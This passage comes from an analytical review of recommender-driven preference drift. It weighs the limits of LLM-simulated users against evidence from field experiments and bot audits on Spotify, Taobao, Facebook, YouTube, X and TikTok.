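Other comparisons show that simulated users are too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language-model simulators with 451 people who worked with AI agents on 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative and less varied than the people, and the agents succeeded more often with the simulators. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) uses 2,790 real sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept considering the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers.

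These studies don't involve recommenders, but the same bias could distort a simulation of drift. In Sparr's simulation, about half of the centrist users left when the recommender tried to make them more extreme. A simulation in which users never leave would miss this loss and overstate how much the recommender gains from manipulation.

Simulated users may also fail to follow their own descriptions. Researchers often give them one set of traits for what they like and another for how long they browse. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that the browsing trait also affects what the simulated users like, which distorts their satisfaction scores.

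Realistic answers are not enough to show that a language model can predict how people will change. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) had three language models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 interventions meant to change views and behaviour on climate change. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regression. But their estimates of how much each intervention changed people's answers were off by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for regression.

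Across countries, the accuracy of the answers had almost no relation to the accuracy of the estimated effects, with a correlation of 0.10. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine cases. The drift caused by a recommender is an effect of this kind, since it is the difference between a user's preferences with the recommender and without it. The models also exaggerated the link between what people believe and what they do. For the model the paper examines most closely, the correlation was 0.39 among the simulated participants, compared with 0.11 among the real ones. All three models were small and from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

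Using several language models is only a partial safeguard. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six models' answers to 60 survey questions with those of real people in 12 countries. All six shared 58% of the variance in their errors, so they could agree and still be wrong. Comparing two countries cancelled out the part of the shared error that was the same in every country, but this reduced the average error only from 20 percentage points to 17.

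Errors in the simulation could cancel in the same way when two recommenders are compared, but only if they affect both equally. A simulation whose users never get bored would favour a greedy recommender over one that varies its content, so that error would not cancel.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to make simulated participants more trustworthy. Researchers can adjust the prompts or the model until the answers seem interchangeable with human ones, or they can measure the remaining error on a sample of real people and correct for it statistically. Under explicit assumptions, the correction gives valid estimates that are more precise and cheaper than those from human participants alone.

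In Zerhoudi's study, subtracting the average error for each question in seven countries reduced the error in the other five from 19 percentage points to 13. The same correction could work for drift. Suppose simulated users drift by 0.30 on average. In a smaller group of real people, the measured drift is 0.10, while simulations of those same people give 0.28. The simulation is 0.18 too high for this group, and subtracting that from 0.30 gives a corrected estimate of 0.12 for all users. Researchers would first need to measure drift in real people, for instance by surveying their tastes before and after they receive randomly assigned recommendations.

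## Do experiments and audits on real platforms show the drift that simulations predict?

Experiments on real platforms show that recommendations change what people consume and sometimes their political opinions, but these changes are much smaller than the drift in most simulations. The two are also hard to compare, because simulated drift is a change in tastes, while studies of real users mostly measure clicks or stated opinions, which can change even when tastes don't.

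### Does personalization narrow what people consume?

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues analysed an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home screen suggested ten podcasts to each of them. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based mainly on the user's music history. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their age group, gender and country.

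The personalized suggestions led to 28.9% more podcast streams per user, and the whole increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Listening also became narrower. Holtz and colleagues measured its variety by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of a user's streams in category $c$. Someone who divides their listening evenly between two categories scores 0.69, and someone who divides it 90 to 10 scores 0.33. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalized group. That comparison could mislead, because personalization drew in a different set of listeners, but the estimate for people who would have listened either way was almost the same, at 11.3%.

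Part of the narrowing may come from how Spotify labels podcasts. A podcast with four category tags counts as a quarter of a stream in each category, so a user who plays only one episode of it has an entropy of 1.39. If the personalized suggestions had fewer tags, entropy would fall even if people's listening was just as varied. Holtz and colleagues could not determine how much of the narrowing this explains.

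Listeners in the personalized group also differed more from one another, by about 6% on a measure of how far each listener's mix of categories is from the group's average. In Davidson and Ye's simulation, opinions similarly spread out under a mostly personal feed and converged under a mostly shared one. The comparison group in this experiment saw popular podcasts, which already push people toward the same choices, so the result doesn't contradict the simulations in which recommendations made users more alike.

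The experiment gives little sign that anyone's tastes changed for long. During the two weeks, users with personalized suggestions also played 10.5% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search, so the suggestions may have influenced what people looked for. But the differences between the groups shrank quickly afterward, and some disappeared. The exposure was also very light, because Spotify never updated the ten suggestions and hid them once the user had played or followed any podcast. The experiment therefore covers only one turn of the feedback loop.

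Other field experiments have had mixed results on narrowing. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Claussen and colleagues in which personalization also narrowed individual consumption, even in unpersonalized parts of the website. In another 2019 experiment, by Lee and Hosanagar, a recommender kept the variety of individual purchases the same or slightly increased it, but concentrated overall sales on fewer products. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the results depend on the algorithm, the setting and the measure. The comparison group may matter too, since replacing suggestions of popular items with personalized ones is different from adding recommendations where there were none.

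### Reinforced interests on Taobao

Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, looked for a longer-term effect in three months of logs from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. They compared "followers", who clicked something on at least 80% of the recommendation pages they saw, with "ignorers", who did so on at most 20%. They represented each user's interests by averaging the vectors of the items the user had clicked or bought, then grouped users by interest at the start of the period and again at the end.

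The followers' clusters were more stable than the ignorers' for clicks, scoring 0.099 against 0.077 on an index where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For purchases, the scores were effectively the same, at 0.065 and 0.064. Ge and colleagues suggest that clicks and purchases differ because people are free to click on whatever interests them but can buy only what they can afford.

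They interpret the greater stability as reinforcement, but it also means that the followers' interests changed less. Drift is usually measured as distance from the starting point, and by that measure this is weak evidence that followers drifted less. Both scores are close to zero, so most of the original clusters had broken up in both groups.

Ge and colleagues also measured reinforcement by how well the original clusters still separated users at the end, but the result depends on the number of clusters. They used 19 to 29 clusters for followers and 15 to 25 for ignorers. The separation score for clicks fell by an average of 48.4 for followers and 51.0 for ignorers, which again suggests that followers' interests were more stable. With 20 clusters for both groups, however, the score fell more for followers (52.2) than for ignorers (50.7).

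The recommendations shown to followers narrowed slightly over the three months, with the average distance between items falling by 0.6%. For ignorers, this distance barely changed. The paper reports extremely small p-values for these differences, but they come from 50 overlapping samples of the same users, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The users also sorted themselves into followers and ignorers, so the recommender may not have caused the difference. People with steady interests may find more to click on in their recommendations.

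### Do feeds change what people think?

Before the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The researchers expected this to reduce polarization on political issues, according to Tech Policy Press. Axios' *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023) reports that polarization did not change significantly over three months.

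The new feed led users to spend much less time on the platforms, according to George Washington University's summary of the study, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). Users also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Some of these changes might make people more polarized and others less, so their effects could have cancelled out.

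For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface so that they could control the recommendations. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage, for 23 minutes on average. In three of the experiments, participants chose up to four more videos after an assigned first one. Each time, a "balanced" recommender offered two videos on each side of the issue, while a "slanted" one offered three on the same side as the last video and one on the other.

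The slanted recommender raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12, but it had hardly any effect on opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only significant changes were in one of the three experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

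The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference. Moderates did respond to whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, so the survey could pick up changes in opinion.

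### Hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to change people's algorithmic feeds on X. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some users, and for others it added such posts from their own side. The study ran for ten days in summer 2024, including three days with no changes to the feed, and 1,256 people completed it.

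Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups, ratings rose by 2.1 degrees when users saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 when they saw more. The confidence intervals are wide, from 0.2 to 4.1 for the rise and from 0.2 to 4.8 for the fall. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of the long-term increase in hostility between US parties.

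The effects don't seem proportional to the number of posts. In the study, users normally saw about 17 hostile posts a day on average. The extension removed about 15 a day for one group and added about four for the other, yet feelings changed by about the same amount. The intervals are wide, so the true effects may differ considerably, but a model in which every post moves the user by the same small step would fit these figures poorly.

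The experiment also does not show that ranking by engagement makes people more hostile. The researchers chose which posts to move, and the changes had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than other political posts. A recommender that maximizes engagement might therefore show more hostile posts only because it shows more political posts.

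### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

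The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A positive effect on opinions is a shift in the conservative direction.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Opinions on policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | No effect | No effect |
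| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01, not significant |

For example, users who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off did not undo such changes. The estimated effect of switching it off is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift.

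Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts and more posts by political activists. Some users then followed conservative activists, whose posts also appear in the chronological feed. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had not.

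This is a real feedback loop, but part of the lasting change is in a stored list of accounts. Most drift simulations have no such list, so any lasting change in them must come from the user's preferences or the recommender's estimate of those preferences. On X, the list could keep a user's feed different even if their tastes returned to where they started.

The direction of the change also differs from most simulations of greedy recommenders, in which users tend to move further toward what they already like, so opposing groups grow apart. On X, the algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents. Opinions seemed to shift mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats changed little, though the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. This pattern fits the idea that people move toward content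 they agree with, but not the idea that they move away from content they disagree with.

It is also unclear how much of the shift came from maximizing engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm clearly favoured popular posts. But Gauthier and colleagues note that its effects also depend on the platform owner's preferences. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, which might explain part of the asymmetry.

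### Is the recommender the cause, or the user?

A user who watches more and more partisan videos may be following the recommender or their own interests. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the two with automated accounts that copied real people. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of US internet users, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had chosen. The other three followed the recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar.

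The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. After accounting for viewing history, the gap was between 0.016 and 0.047, depending on the rule, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. The gap was widest for people who had watched the most far-right content. In the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, the users who clicked at random were the ones who saw increasingly extreme content.

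Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommender, if anything, moderates what people watch. But the real people in the experiment were also using YouTube's recommendations and picked the ones they liked, so the experiment doesn't compare YouTube with and without a recommender. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the tastes that the bots copied. The experiment can show that a far-right viewer now wants more partisan videos than YouTube suggests, but not how the viewer came to want them.

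A second experiment measured how quickly the influence of past viewing on recommendations fades. Bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching the videos in a centrist user's history. Within about 30 videos, far-right content had almost disappeared from the sidebar, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. The homepage changed more slowly, and a small share of far-right videos remained there after 90 videos.

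In several models, an early wrong estimate of a user's preferences persists, and the preferences gradually come to match it. This is less likely to happen in YouTube's sidebar, at least, because a recommender that responds to 30 recent videos would soon correct the estimate, unless the user's preferences or habits had already changed. Audits that use bots can't test whether this happens, because bots have no preferences.

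The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content. The results may therefore not apply to the recommender that prompted the original concerns, or to other platforms. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, for example, reports that TikTok showed bots a disproportionate amount of Republican content. It separately examines the cause by modeling what engagement alone would have produced, since a feed can be skewed for reasons other than maximizing engagement. Like other bot audits, it doesn't measure how people respond to what a platform shows them.

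### Have platforms compared planners with myopic recommenders?

None of these experiments compares a planning recommender with a myopic one. Platforms do run such comparisons, but they report engagement rather than preference drift. Ie and colleagues tested their planner, SlateQ, on simulated users and live YouTube traffic, and reported higher engagement than with the existing system. Later reports, discussed above, describe gains from reinforcement learning on a platform with about a billion users and from forecasts of listening habits at Spotify. Facebook has also experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications.

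No published report of these systems measures whether users' preferences moved further under the planner. A rise in engagement isn't enough to show that they did, because it could come from better items, a better order, more return visits or changed tastes. In simulations, planners have raised engagement in all of these ways.

YouTube's test of ranking tabloid-style videos lower comes closest to evidence of slow change. Watch time fell at first but later rose above the comparison group's. Users may have lost their taste for such videos, come to trust the recommendations more, or been more likely to stay on the platform.

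A platform could separate these explanations by keeping some users on a myopic version for a year and others on a planner, then showing both groups the same randomly chosen items. Any difference in what they picked could not then come from what they were offered. The platform would also have to follow up people who left, or it might mistake a change in the mix of users for a change in taste. Spotify already has part of what this test needs. Holtz and colleagues mention "long-term hold out" groups that Spotify excludes from experiments on its home screen.

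### Why might a trial miss real drift?

Trials may be too short to detect drift. Guess and colleagues' experiment lasted three months, the X algorithm study seven weeks, and the YouTube sessions less than half an hour. Researchers on a related Facebook experiment, which reduced posts from like-minded sources, acknowledged that it did not capture the "cumulative effects" of years of use, according to Engadget's *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds*. In its summary of the X study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues.

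Small effects are also difficult to detect. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people for their experiments and think they may be near the limit for studies that take this much time. If recommendations have an effect too small for these experiments to detect, controlled experiments may never find it.

Participants also enter experiments after years of exposure. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed internal documents in 2021, criticised the timing of the Facebook experiment in an interview reported by Stars and Stripes (2023). She argued that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined very large groups that would fill their feeds with problematic content even if posts appeared in chronological order. Facebook had also introduced some of its strongest measures against extreme posts before the election, so the trial did not test its usual algorithm.

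The X study supports the first part of this argument. If Gauthier and colleagues had tested only switching the algorithm off, as the Facebook experiment did, they would have found no political effect. Switching an algorithm on can therefore have an effect even when switching it off shows none. The two platforms differ, so the Facebook result may have a different explanation.

Random assignment of individuals also misses effects that reach everyone. Suppose ranking by engagement leads creators to write angrier posts, and these make all users 5 degrees colder toward the other party. A trial that moves 1% of users to a chronological feed would find no difference, because both groups read the same creators. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their experiments, which kept the supply of videos largely fixed. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to change the algorithm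 for a whole country or for separate communities, which would leave far fewer units to compare.

### Shouldn't fast drift be easy to detect?

Many of the simulations predict drift within days, which is an objection to these explanations. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, showing a user an item twenty times can bring their preferences close to it. Users in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues move most of the way to a new set of preferences in ten steps. Participants in the study by Piccardi and colleagues saw an average of 158 posts a day, or about 1,100 during the week of treatment. If each post counted as one simulated step, a week would be enough time for large changes. Yet even a strong intervention moved feelings by only about 2 degrees out of 100.

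The strength of this objection depends on how much the trial changed what people chose to watch. Liu and colleagues' slanted recommender changed the share of liberal videos people chose by only 6 to 12 percentage points. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, with the weights used earlier, that difference over four videos would change opinions by about 0.02 to 0.05 on the study's scale. The smallest effects the experiments could reliably detect were 0.02 to 0.04, so even this model, in which opinions change quickly, predicts an effect near that limit.

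Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, the same experiment might show no effect, because an item and its exact opposite change preferences in the same way. A null result therefore counts against some simulations more than others, although there is other evidence against this rule.

Fast drift could also explain why switching an algorithm off has little effect. If preferences settle after a few dozen items, long-standing users have already moved as far as they will, and a trial can find further movement only if the new feed shifts their preferences in a different direction. New users should therefore show the largest changes. The Spotify experiment comes closest to testing this, because its participants were new to podcasts on the service. Their listening changed within two weeks but soon reverted, whereas a self-reinforcing preference would have grown stronger. However, ten suggestions may have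 been too few to start that process.

A defender of the simulations can instead reply that the step sizes are arbitrary. Researchers often choose them so that a run finishes quickly, and a smaller step can reach the same end state more slowly. But then the simulation doesn't predict what happens over weeks or years, so neither a null result nor a positive one is much evidence about its time scale.

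Slow drift would matter only if it accumulated. Suppose a feed makes people 0.1 degrees colder toward the other party each week. After seven weeks, the change would be 0.7 degrees, too small for a trial like that of Piccardi and colleagues to detect. If none of the change faded, it would reach 52 degrees in ten years, but if a tenth of the accumulated change faded each week, it would level off at about 1 degree.

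The evidence on whether these effects fade is mixed. The podcast listeners returned to their earlier habits, and participants in the study by Piccardi and colleagues reported different levels of anger and sadness while using their altered feeds, but showed no significant difference in a survey afterwards. On X, however, the algorithm's effects appear to last, at least partly because people keep following the accounts it introduced them to. A trial that resets the list of followed accounts for some users could show whether their opinions then return to where they were.
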